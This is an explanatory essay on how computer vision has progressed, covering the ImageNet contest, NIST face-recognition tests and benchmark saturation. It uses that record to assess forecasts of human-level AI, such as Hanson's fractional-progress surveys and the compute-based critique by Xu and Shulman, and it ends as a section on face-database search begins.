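# Will progress in machine vision and robotics stall? What the record of computer vision says about forecasting AI

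## What would it mean for progress in machine vision and robotics to stall?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information about the world from images and video. It is part of machine perception, which also uses sensors such as microphones, touch sensors and laser rangefinders. Robotics connects perception to a machine that can move. Researchers have worked on computer vision since the early 1960s, and progress has been so uneven that some of them came to think human-level AI is a century or more away, or that the field will never reach it. Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly every mental task that people can do, though sources differ on whether physical work also counts. Vision is useful for checking these arguments because researchers have scored their systems on shared sets of images for about thirty years, so anyone can compare old forecasts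 with the results.

A stall is a period of years in which the capability of machines barely improves. People have to infer capability from test scores, demonstrations and products, and any of these can stop improving for reasons that have little to do with capability.

### From pixels to actions

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. Vision researchers try to extract several things from that grid: the names of the objects (recognition), where they are in the picture (detection), how far away and how large they are (measurement), where they go from one video frame to the next (tracking), and what is happening overall (scene understanding). A program can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, such as naming a dog correctly but being unable to estimate the dog's distance.

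Szeliski (2022), in *Computer Vision*, a standard textbook, explains that vision is difficult because it is an inverse problem. Physics determines the image that a given scene, lights and camera produce, and computer graphics calculates that image well. Vision has to recover the scene from the image, which does not contain enough information to do so on its own. In one of his illustrations, a white square in shadow has exactly the same brightness as a black square in the light. To tell them apart, a program needs assumptions about how the world usually looks, which come either from physics and statistics or from learning on very many examples.

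A robot then has to act on the result. Suppose it must pick up a mug. Software finds the mug in the camera image, estimates its distance and which way the handle points, chooses a grasp, and converts the grasp into motor commands. Because the arm never ends up exactly where planned, the camera takes another picture and the process repeats. Roboticists call grasping, moving and using objects "manipulation". It requires more than good vision, since a robot that locates the mug perfectly can still drop it. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley whose career began well before the current methods, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020) that perception in animals exists to guide action and doesn't benefit them without it. He argued that scientists impose divisions such as "object detection" and "3D reconstruction" on a single process. If he is right, a score on any one of these tasks measures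 only part of vision.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems over time. The most influential one in vision is the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that every team trains its system on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The system must then label new photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories, while the organisers withhold the correct labels.

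Each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple, so the rules allow five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label. The 2014 winner, a Google system, had a top-5 error of 6.7%, or about 6,700 of the 100,000 test images.

A benchmark score is usually compared with a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on those conditions. One person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more got 5.1% wrong, while another who practised on only 100 and labelled 258 got 12.0% wrong. The same Google system was therefore worse than one human and much better than the other. Nearly half of the second person's mistakes came from overlooking that the right category was on the list, so "human level" on this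 test depends partly on how well somebody has memorised a thousand labels.

We can also measure the speed of progress by its halving time, the time in which an error rate falls by half. Percentage points are misleading near zero, because a fall from 2% error to 1% is only one point but removes half of the mistakes. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, which gives a halving time of 4 × ln 2 / ln(28.2/6.7), or about 1.9 years. This figure is rough because it comes from only five contests, and the organisers changed some of the categories in the early years.

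No error rate can keep halving forever, though. Russakovsky and colleagues found that about 0.3% of the images they checked had the wrong official label. At the 2010–2014 pace, the error rate would have fallen to that level in roughly nine years. It would then have levelled off, no matter how well the machines could see.

### A short history of the field

Seymour Papert's *The Summer Vision Project* (1966) divided work on computer vision among a group of summer workers. The best-known story about early computer vision is instead that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, gave an undergraduate that summer to get a computer to describe what a camera saw. The group's programs were to split a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects. The goal for July was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did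 not overlap, on a plain background. The goal for August was to handle cigarette packs with writing on them and busier backgrounds, and after that tools and cups.

In *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a laboratory mailing list, Turk (2016) reports hearing Minsky say that the group had not been so naïve, and points out that the memo aims at part of a visual system, not vision as a whole. The memo partly supports this. Bricks on a plain background sound like a reasonable summer's work, but adding cups and tools by the end of August sounds too ambitious. A decade later, according to the Cornell psychologist Shimon Edelman, what progress there was still tended to be in "blocks worlds", artificial scenes made of simple solids. The optimism was real even if the anecdote is embroidered. Szeliski writes that some pioneers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon expected vision to be an easy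 step on the way to the harder problems of reasoning and planning.

The limits of computers shaped much of the research that followed. Malik recalls that researchers would find the edges in an image of 256 by 256 pixels and discard the rest, because they lacked the memory and processing power to keep it. They hoped that edges would be enough, since people can understand line drawings. Through the 1980s and 1990s, researchers developed a good deal of mathematics for recovering shape, motion and three-dimensional structure. Much of it worked, but progress in recognising everyday objects was slower.

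By the 2000s the usual approach to recognition relied on hand-designed features. A researcher wrote a rule for summarising a small patch of an image, for example by the directions in which its brightness changes, and a learning algorithm then sorted images by their summaries. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) explains that good features had to reflect a huge variety of images, too many for anyone to work from by hand. Li's group responded by building ImageNet, the collection behind the contest. When they began, the most popular dataset had twenty kinds of object. ImageNet had 15 million images in 21,841 categories, labelled by some fifty thousand online workers.

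Programs using hand-designed features won the contest in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won easily with a neural network, a program with 60 million adjustable numbers that learned its own features from raw pixels. Within two years almost every team had switched to neural networks. This is the standard example of a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress that was not visible in earlier data.

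The idea was old. In *Helping robots see the big picture*, Yann LeCun, who worked on such networks in the 1980s, attributes the delay to hardware: "We just did not have the computers that we needed." Researchers also lacked the labelled images. Later accounts of what happened in 2012 therefore separate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance.

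The leading systems of the 2020s learn from images and text together. A user can give one a photograph and ask about it in ordinary words, and no one has to choose a list of labels beforehand.

### Four things people call a plateau

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the 2021 AI Index, an annual statistical report, found that gains on vision benchmarks were flattening. The flattening could have meant several things.

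A stall could have meant that particular benchmarks were saturated, with scores so near the maximum that the benchmarks no longer measured progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tests for saturation with two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. To measure the first condition, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. It then converts this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. The paper examined 60 benchmarks, all of them text-based, and 29 scored 0.7 or higher on this index.

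Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their index can be high even when scores are low. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, their formula gives about 0.70. If the two scores were 50% and 48%, the index would rise to about 0.92, although the best model still gets half the questions wrong. The count of 29 therefore cannot be read as 29 solved tasks. Saturation would show up as scores bunched near the maximum, together with clear differences between the same models on a newer and harder test.

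A single method can also stop improving while the field continues to progress. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the best entry built on hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winning rate of 25.8%. The Toronto neural network's error rate was 16.4%. One contest is weak evidence that a method has stalled, but it is the right kind of evidence, because it shows one type of system failing to improve on a test where another type still gains. Identifying this kind of stall requires a rival method for comparison. Without the Toronto entry, the 2012 results would have looked as if the whole field had stalled. A method's plateau is also not always permanent, since neural networks had themselves spent decades out of favour.

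The claim that the whole field has stopped is much stronger than the other three, and it is the only one that describes a stall. Showing it would require flat results for years on old benchmarks that still had room for improvement, on new benchmarks, and on practical tasks, while many people were still trying to improve them. The last condition matters because, as Ott and colleagues point out, results on a benchmark also go flat when researchers lose interest in it.

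They also sorted 1,079 curves of record scores on vision and language benchmarks by shape. In 460 the record rose fairly steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat and then jumped. So more than a fifth of the curves had what looked like a plateau before the record rose again, which makes one flat curve very weak evidence of a stall. That share is not the odds that any particular plateau will end, because the sorting put every curve into one of three groups and left out benchmarks with fewer than five record results.

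Finally, capability can grow while use does not. Malik blames this on a "fallacy of the successful first step". For many vision problems, he says, half of the solution takes a minute, 90% a day, 99% five years, and 99.99% perhaps more than a lifetime. How accurate a product must be depends on the job. A few wrong pictures in an image search are harmless, but a mistake by a car at 60 miles per hour can be dangerous. Malik's numbers are off the cuff, but going from 99% to 99.99% would mean cutting errors a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven halvings. Even at the early ImageNet pace, that would take about thirteen years, during which error rates would fall rapidly but the product would still not be ready. The sign of this kind of plateau is that errors keep falling on fresh tests while counts of actual use, such as driverless trips or robots working unattended, stay flat.

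### Why forecasters watch vision

Part of the reason is that progress in vision is well recorded. Ott and colleagues found 2,447 vision benchmarks with published results, compared with 1,318 for language. Image tests are also easy to repeat because anyone can run a new system on the same files, while repeating a robot trial requires the robot, the room and the objects it handles.

The history of computer vision also includes a famous forecasting mistake, in which early researchers assumed that vision would be easy to program. Malik's explanation is that people see without conscious effort, whereas chess and theorem-proving feel difficult and so got more respect (a contrast later called Moravec's paradox). Anyone who doubts a confident timeline forecast, meaning a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated capability, can cite this as a case where experts were confident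 and wrong.

A more ambitious argument is that the pace of computer vision might indicate the pace of AI as a whole, because visual processing takes up a very large part of the cerebral cortex in people and other primates. This argument can be combined with what can be called the fractional-progress method, which divides the time a field has taken so far by the share of the way to human level it has covered. A field that had covered a tenth of the distance in thirty years would need three hundred in all. The share is hard to estimate because cortical area measures how much tissue primates devote to seeing, and nobody has shown that this tracks how hard sight is to build in a machine.

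## Why did some researchers conclude that human-level AI was centuries away?

Some relied on the history of vision research, and others asked AI veterans how far their fields had come. The vision argument came up in August 2010 in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a mathematics graduate student's post on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often argue about the future of AI. One commenter doubted that human-level AI was only decades away and thought a century or two more likely. Another replied that a century is a very long time, since people could barely fly a hundred years earlier. A third agreed with the long estimate, citing a remark by Marvin Minsky about edge detectors.

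### Minsky, Marr and the lost twenty years

An edge detector is a program that marks where one thing in a picture ends and another begins. The simplest kind measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and keeps the pixels where the change is large. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who moved to MIT in the 1970s, developed a theory of sight that starts with edge detection. In his theory, the visual system first sketches the edges, then works out how far away the visible surfaces are and how they slope, and finally assembles three-dimensional descriptions of objects. Marr set the direction of vision research for years, and students read his papers early in their training.

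Minsky thought the effort had been a waste, concluding, "We've lost twenty years." Daniel Crevier's history of AI quotes him as saying that Marr's arrival gave MIT the most famous vision group in the world and the one with the fewest results. Minsky thought the edge finders based on Marr's theories were slightly worse than the ones the group already had.

The commenter reasoned that finding edges is only a small part of seeing, and seeing only a small part of thinking, so if the best people in the field had made no progress on edges in twenty years, human-level AI would take centuries. The commenter added that researchers could not measure progress rigorously because they had no standard way to test an edge detector.

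These two points are hard to reconcile, because if nobody could test edge detectors, Minsky couldn't know that the new ones were worse. He did hedge with "as far as I can see". Even taken at face value, his remark is that one method failed to improve, which is a much weaker claim than that the whole field had stalled. Crevier didn't expect human-level AI to take centuries either. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *AI*, he predicted in the book that computers would reason with common sense by about 2020.

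Burfoot (2010) made the complaint about testing at length in *Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision*, observing that papers on evaluation often began by admitting that some heavily studied problem still had no good test. Ordinary experiments don't help much. Photographing the same scene twice in the same light gives nearly the same picture, and a program will give the same answer both times, but that doesn't show whether the answer is good. Researchers had proposed tests for edge detectors, but there was little agreement about them. The bibliography of *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) includes both a formal framework for evaluating edge detectors objectively and a paper on the inconsistencies of such evaluations.

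Burfoot wanted to score vision programs by how well they compress images. A program that assigns an image the probability P can store it in −log₂ P bits, so a program that predicts images better produces smaller files. Burfoot suggested filming a road and having programs compete to compress the footage. A program that treated cars as rigid bodies would save some space, and one that also modelled wheels and windscreens would save more. Nobody would need to label the footage. Vision researchers instead united around labelled benchmarks, and the ImageNet contest began the same year.

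A respondent on LessWrong objected that the Minsky argument relied on the wrong task. Unlike edge detection, the respondent said, object recognition had benchmarks that allowed results to be compared, and those results were improving. The respondent pointed to Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT and said that recent systems matched people on quick recognition tasks. *Throwing Down the Visual Intelligence Gauntlet* (Tan, Leibo and Poggio, 2012) was later similar but more guarded, reporting that machines had matched or beaten people in narrow areas such as detecting faces and reading printed characters, but that truly intelligent machines were still far off.

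The two commenters then argued about how a program could find the outline of a tree trunk. A simple edge detector marks every ridge in the bark and misses the edge between the trunk and its background. The replier called this a problem of scale. If a program blurs the image, the ridges disappear and the outline remains, and the human retina does something similar by passing on the picture at several levels of detail. But the skeptic was right that finding the meaningful edges is hard. Blurring doesn't help when the trunk is in front of a wall of the same brightness, or when a shadow has a sharper outline than the tree. In those cases a program needs some idea of what trees look like.

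The skeptic also cited a Hewlett-Packard webcam that detected white faces but not black ones, and the person who replied said that consumer products lag well behind research. One faulty webcam is decent evidence of what people could buy but weak evidence of the state of the field.

I think the argument fails mainly because it assumes that researchers must build vision in order, with edges first.

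Researchers still disagreed about what makes a good edge detector when a neural network that learned its features from raw pixels won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Twenty years of slow progress on edge detection therefore did not have to mean that recognition would improve just as slowly.

### Hanson's question to the veterans

Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. That year he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI and assessed the field's previous two decades. The demonstration that impressed him most was a vision program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges had marked 601 of its 2,247 video–sentence pairs (26.7%) as true and only 178 (7.9%) as describing something worth mentioning. Hanson considered this a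 good result for such a hard problem.

He then guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If that was typical, he wrote, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and maybe "a great many centuries".

The fractional-progress method estimates that a field that has covered a share f of the distance to human-level AI in T years has T/f − T years to go. If the field has covered 5% in twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years, and 380 remain. If it has covered 10%, the total is 200 years, and 180 remain.

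Hanson's method is attractive because it asks experts only about their field's past, which they have watched, and experts are often bad at predicting their field's future. He also told people to judge their field as they had conceived of it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could redefine it in hindsight as whatever had gone well and report great progress.

Over the next five years, Hanson asked other researchers he met the same question. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the forecasting research group AI Impacts kept updating, collects their answers. A dash means Hanson recorded no answer about the pace.

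| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
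| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Accelerating |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Accelerating |
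| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Accelerating |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Accelerating |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | – |

No one on this list gave an estimate for computer vision. Meese comes closest, but he studies the first stages of vision in people, so his 5% probably describes how well scientists understand human sight, not how much machines can see.

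The two robotics answers are more relevant. Legault's 5% implies 400 years in all. Dollar's "less than 1%" implies more than 2,000, although he was talking about grasping, which may well be harder than the rest of robotics. Both men also said progress was accelerating, which the division ignores.

Everyone who answered in 2012 described a steady pace, but of the six who discussed pace in later years, four reported acceleration. Kelley placed it in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the previous five, so all three dated its start to between about 2011 and 2013. Neural networks took over image recognition in the same period. This could be a coincidence with so few respondents, but it is what one would expect if the trend had changed partway through the survey.

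### A different sample gives a different century

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares Hanson's answers with those from a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents to the 2016 survey reported how long they had worked in their area. They also estimated what fraction of the gap between the area and human-level ability when they started had since closed. They named 42 subfields, including computer vision, visual perception and robotics.

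For each answer, AI Impacts did Hanson's division, subtracted the years already worked, and adjusted the result to count from 2020. It left out four of the 111 responses because they reported progress of 100% or more.

| Respondents | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, about 15 people | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
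| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field (38) | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107) | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field (69) | 24 | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years looks more precise than it is. It is exactly what follows from an answer of 5% in 2012: 400 years in total, minus the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. If the typical respondent had said 10%, the result would have been 172 years. Choosing 10% instead of 5% therefore changes the result by 200 years, and few people could say with confidence which is right for their field, because nobody has yet reached the goal.

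Hanson suggested that his estimates were longer because he asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 data partly support this, since estimates lengthen with experience, but the eight veterans' estimate was still 230 years shorter than that of Hanson's respondents, though eight is a very small group. In its 2016 review of the evidence on timelines, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy noted another weakness, that Hanson's respondents were people he happened to ask.

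Experience may matter so much because newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. It may also matter because most of the progress was recent, in which case veterans and newcomers could agree completely about history and still give very different answers. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years would accurately report 10%, which implies 180 years to go at that rate. Someone who joined for the last five would report, just as accurately, that the field had covered 8 of the 98 percentage points that remained, which implies about 56 years to go.

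AI Impacts found that 67% of the 2016 respondents thought their field was speeding up, compared with four of the nine people in Hanson's survey who gave an opinion. This favours the second explanation, though it doesn't rule out the first. If the acceleration continued, even the shorter estimates would be too long.

The answers were also odd in that researchers who described their area as machine learning or deep learning as a whole gave answers implying a median of 32 years, while those who named a narrow subfield gave answers implying 44. Human-level ability across all of machine learning should take at least as long as human-level ability in one part of it. But the overall median of 36 years exactly matched the median answer when the same survey asked directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The survey also asked that question in other ways, and those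 answers were less consistent, so the match may be partly luck.

### What counts as a tenth of the way?

To estimate a date for human-level AI from these answers, AI Impacts had to assume that progress continues at the average past rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

The choice of the median greatly affects the estimate. If human-level AI needed only language, Cardie's 20% would put it about 80 years after 2013. If it needed every subfield on Hanson's list, it would have to wait for explanations that people can understand, which Husfeldt's answer implies would take nearly 4,000 years. Hanson thought the median too optimistic. In *The Age of Em* he estimated two to four centuries for half of the subfields, and longer for a broadly capable AI because it would probably need most of them. AI Impacts raises the opposite possibility, that people might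 call an AI general after success in a few subfields. It also points out that some necessary subfields may not exist yet, so nobody can report progress in them.

A percentage estimate of progress also depends on what is being counted. Hanson leans towards the view that intelligence consists of a very large number of tricks, each about as hard to find as the next. If so, "5% of the way" means that researchers have found one trick in twenty, and it makes sense to estimate the remaining time from the past rate of progress. But if intelligence depends on a few general principles, a field could look stuck at 5% until someone finds the one it lacks.

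Mitchell's answer allows a small test of this. Her research on analogy used letter puzzles, in which a solver sees one string of letters change and has to make the matching change to another. At 5% per twenty years, analogical reasoning should have advanced by another 2.5% in the decade after she answered. Around the end of that decade, a critic of Hanson's method gave an OpenAI language model ten random puzzles of this kind, and it got nine right. Letter puzzles cover only a small part of analogical reasoning, and ten is a tiny sample, but researchers in the field used these puzzles as test problems, and the model's makers had not set out to solve them.

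### The savings account and the 10⁵³-fold computer

Mark Xu, working from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected to the division itself. If one dollar grows by 10% a year toward a goal of ten billion dollars, it reaches one billion, a tenth of the goal, after about 217 years. It reaches the goal about 24 years later, because each tenfold increase takes about 24 years. Someone who multiplied the first 217 years by ten would expect the whole process to take 2,174 years.

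The division works if we count tenfold increases instead of dollars. Going from one dollar to ten billion takes ten of them. The saver completes the first after 24 years, so division predicts a total of 240 years, which is about right. The accuracy of a forecast by division therefore depends on the scale people use to judge their progress, and Hanson's respondents had no agreed scale.

Xu and Shulman then asked what else would happen during 372 more years of business as usual. The twenty years that Hanson's respondents had in mind were years of explosive growth in computing, and a straight extrapolation of their progress assumes that the growth continues too. The sum goes as follows:

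1. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Over 372 years that multiplies it by roughly 10⁵, and spending on the largest training run could grow in step.
2. The price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold about every 7.7 years. That happens 48 times in 372 years, so each dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as much.
3. Together these give a 10⁵³-fold increase in training compute.
4. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Xu and Shulman took as the state of the art, used about 10²³ operations. The largest training run in 2392 would use about 10⁷⁶.

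Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At that limit, all the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 4.5 billion years could power roughly 10⁵⁵ erasures at room temperature, 10²¹ times fewer than the 10⁷⁶ operations. Xu and Shulman accept that the growth could never go that far. They argue that evolution produced human brains with vastly less computation, so a method implying that AI needs 10⁷⁶ operations must contain an error.

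They repeated the calculation for the 142-year estimate from the 2016 veterans and got about 10⁴³ operations. They consider this figure more arguable but still extremely high, because it is about what evolution might have used and assumes no advantage from deliberate design. The estimates of 32 and 36 years have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the years before 2016, the compute used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, mostly because developers spent more, and nobody can increase spending at that rate for three decades.

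Xu and Shulman conclude that judged progress will speed up as computing grows, with much of the apparent distance to human level covered near the end. They draw a comparison with brain evolution. Most people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history, and the human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as theirs. A field that has covered 5% of the distance would need another 380 years at a steady 0.25 percentage points a year, but only about 22 years if the share covered doubles every five years.

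One could reply that compute may not be the bottleneck, because researchers might not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers, and the missing ideas might take centuries to find. The 10⁵³-fold increase would then happen along the way without being a requirement, and the absurdity would disappear. This position is reasonable, but Hanson would have trouble adopting it. He has argued that researchers can explore new algorithms largely because hardware improves, and he has measured the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy instead of years. Both suggest that he thinks progress depends on growing resources.

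A defender could also say that if each further step in AI takes many times more computing power than the last, explosive growth in computing power should produce steady progress. Then the remaining 95% really would need something like the full increase. Brains are a counterexample, unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky. We would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life however unlikely it was to appear, so we can't tell from our existence alone how much luck was involved. Xu and Shulman doubt that luck makes intelligence look much easier to produce than it is, partly because similar abilities evolved in separate lineages.

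One weakness in Xu and Shulman's objection is that experienced researchers should have noticed progress speeding up if it had been exponential all along, yet in 2012 Hanson's respondents said it hadn't sped up. Xu and Shulman can cite the later answers and the 2016 survey, but the early answers remain a problem for their argument. The argument is strong enough to discredit 2392 as a forecast, but it doesn't provide a replacement date, because nobody knows how much computing, or how many ideas, it would take to get from 5% to 100%.

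### Hanson's later estimate

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still expects human-level AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several. He also thinks AI progress is unlikely to be "lumpy", meaning that a few large jumps account for most of it, so he expects plenty of warning. The 2012 ImageNet result was arguably a lump, but only in one field, and Hanson's claim is about AI as a whole.

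In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. His answer is undated, but he mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news, which places it in the early 2020s. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

This is more than two centuries earlier than 2392, and part of the difference may be that Hanson was also counting emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains. He thinks the first human-level machine is slightly more likely to be an emulation than a descendant of language models. An emulation could arrive without the AI subfields first reaching human-level ability.

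His reasons had changed too. He recalled leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley after reading about exciting AI demonstrations in 1983, sure that machines were about to overtake people. He said similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He now preferred to look at where income went. Far more went to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI, whose share was tiny and rising very slowly.

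Anyone can check this measure, which is a clear improvement on asking people for percentages. But income tracks how much people use AI, and use can lag behind capability for years while products are too unreliable to sell. AI's share of income can therefore stay small during rapid technical progress, then rise with little warning if many products become good enough at about the same time.

### Shulman's own late date

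Around 2013, well before the argument with Xu, Shulman himself put his median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe. When someone pressed him to name a year, he averaged his recent estimates and got 2083, which he called neither stable nor solid.

Shulman based his case partly on how software had improved in games, speech, vision and navigation, where he saw no sign that big innovations were arriving much faster than before. Projecting those trends forward, he expected machines to take decades to match people even on many tasks that seemed far easier than general intelligence. Researchers had already worked on AI for about sixty years, with rapidly improving hardware, and he expected hardware to improve much more slowly later in the century. He also cited Hanson's survey, but noted that nobody had yet extended it to the fields making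 the most progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was far too late. If he learned that human-level AI had arrived only in 2120, with no great catastrophe to delay it, he would think it more likely that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had nearly stopped within ten or twenty years of when he was writing. He would also think it more likely that academic AI had stagnated, and that the machine learning methods financial traders were working hard to advance had hit a plateau, stayed secret or never become general. It seemed to him that such a late arrival would require a lot of surprises.

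Shulman answered that some of them were hardly surprising. Chip features would approach the size of atoms on about that schedule, he said, and the stagnation people were talking about was slower growth. He then asked Yudkowsky how much of the remaining distance AI had covered between 2002 and 2012, and how much between 1992 and 2002. This splits Hanson's question in two, which improves it because comparing the two decades would reveal any acceleration.

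One weakness of Yudkowsky's argument is that AI could arrive late without everything on his list coming true. A shortage of ideas, for example, could delay it even if Moore's law continued. Shulman's trend projection was also vulnerable, because a break in the trend would invalidate it and the Toronto network had won the ImageNet contest only the year before. The participants did discuss machine learning's recent successes, and one suggested looking for their effect in the performance statistics for particular tasks.

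## How fast has computer vision improved since the 1990s?

Error rates on standard vision tests have halved every one to three years in good periods and barely changed in bad ones. No single test covers the whole period since the 1990s with the same pictures, so a long record has to be joined together from several shorter ones. Joining them carelessly can change the apparent rate of progress by a factor of several.

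### Faces, 1993 to 2010

Face recognition has the longest record. The US government began testing it in 1993 under a programme named FERET, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, later took over the testing. In the basic task, a program compares two photographs and returns a score for how alike the faces are. A pair that scores at or above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

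The program can miss, scoring two photographs of the same person below the threshold, or it can falsely match two strangers. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false matches. A miss rate therefore means little on its own, since a program that matched everybody with everybody would never miss. So testers set each program's threshold to produce the same false-match rate, traditionally one in a thousand, and compare their miss rates.

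| Year | Photographs | False-match rate | Miss rate of a leading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | FERET, taken on different days | 1 in 1,000 | 79% |
| 1997 | Same as 1993 | 1 in 1,000 | 54% |
| 2002 | US visa photographs | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 2006 | Same as 2002 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 2006 | New high-resolution portraits | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 2010 | Same as 2002 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2026 | Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
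| 2026 | Visa against border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
| 2026 | Border against kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% |

The 79% starting point is slightly uncertain because sources disagree about where it came from. Jackson (2007), in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, reported it as the result of the only program tested in 1993. According to Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009), in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, it comes from a later reconstruction of an early method, which needed someone to mark the centres of the eyes. The 1997 program, from the University of Southern California, found the faces by itself. Both figures refer to the same photographs, so the fall from 79% to 54% is real, and if anything it understates the progress because the later program had less help. The fall was still slow, with a halving time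 of about seven years.

The 2002 test used different photographs, which could have made programs look better if they were easier to match. Phillips and colleagues checked by running the same old, standard program on both sets. It missed 87% of the FERET pairs and 80% of the visa pairs, so the visa photographs were slightly easier, but not nearly enough to explain the fall from 54% to 20%.

The best part of the record runs from 2002 to 2010, because NIST reused the same visa photographs. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) gives the lowest miss rate on them as 20% in 2002, 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010. The miss rate therefore halved about every 1.3 years (8 × ln 2 / ln(20/0.3)), at nearly the same pace in each half of the period. The face recognition industry had not yet switched to neural networks, so rapid progress in vision began before that switch.

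The other 2006 figure, 0.8%, is more likely to appear in a headline. It comes from portraits with about 400 pixels between the eyes, compared with 75 in the visa photographs. The portraits were easier to match, and even the old standard program missed only 39% of the pairs, about half its usual rate. The drop from 20% to 0.8% is a 25-fold improvement. Using the visa photographs that both tests shared, Phillips and colleagues could attribute a factor of 7.7 to better software. Sharper pictures and steadier lighting account for much of the rest. Calculating the halving time from 0.8% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010 therefore gives 2.8 years, more than twice the correct figure.

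All these photographs show cooperative people facing the camera in decent light. When the 2006 testers compared the high-resolution portraits with pictures taken in uncontrolled lighting, the lowest miss rate rose from 0.8% to 11%. The 1.3-year halving time applies to passport-style pictures, and progress on faces photographed in the street may have been slower.

### Searching a database, 2010 to 2018

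Police more often want to identify an unknown person. The program then has to search a database, which is harder because every other person in it is a possible false match. In NIST's 2010 test, the best program ranked the right person first in about 92% of searches among 1.6 million criminal records.

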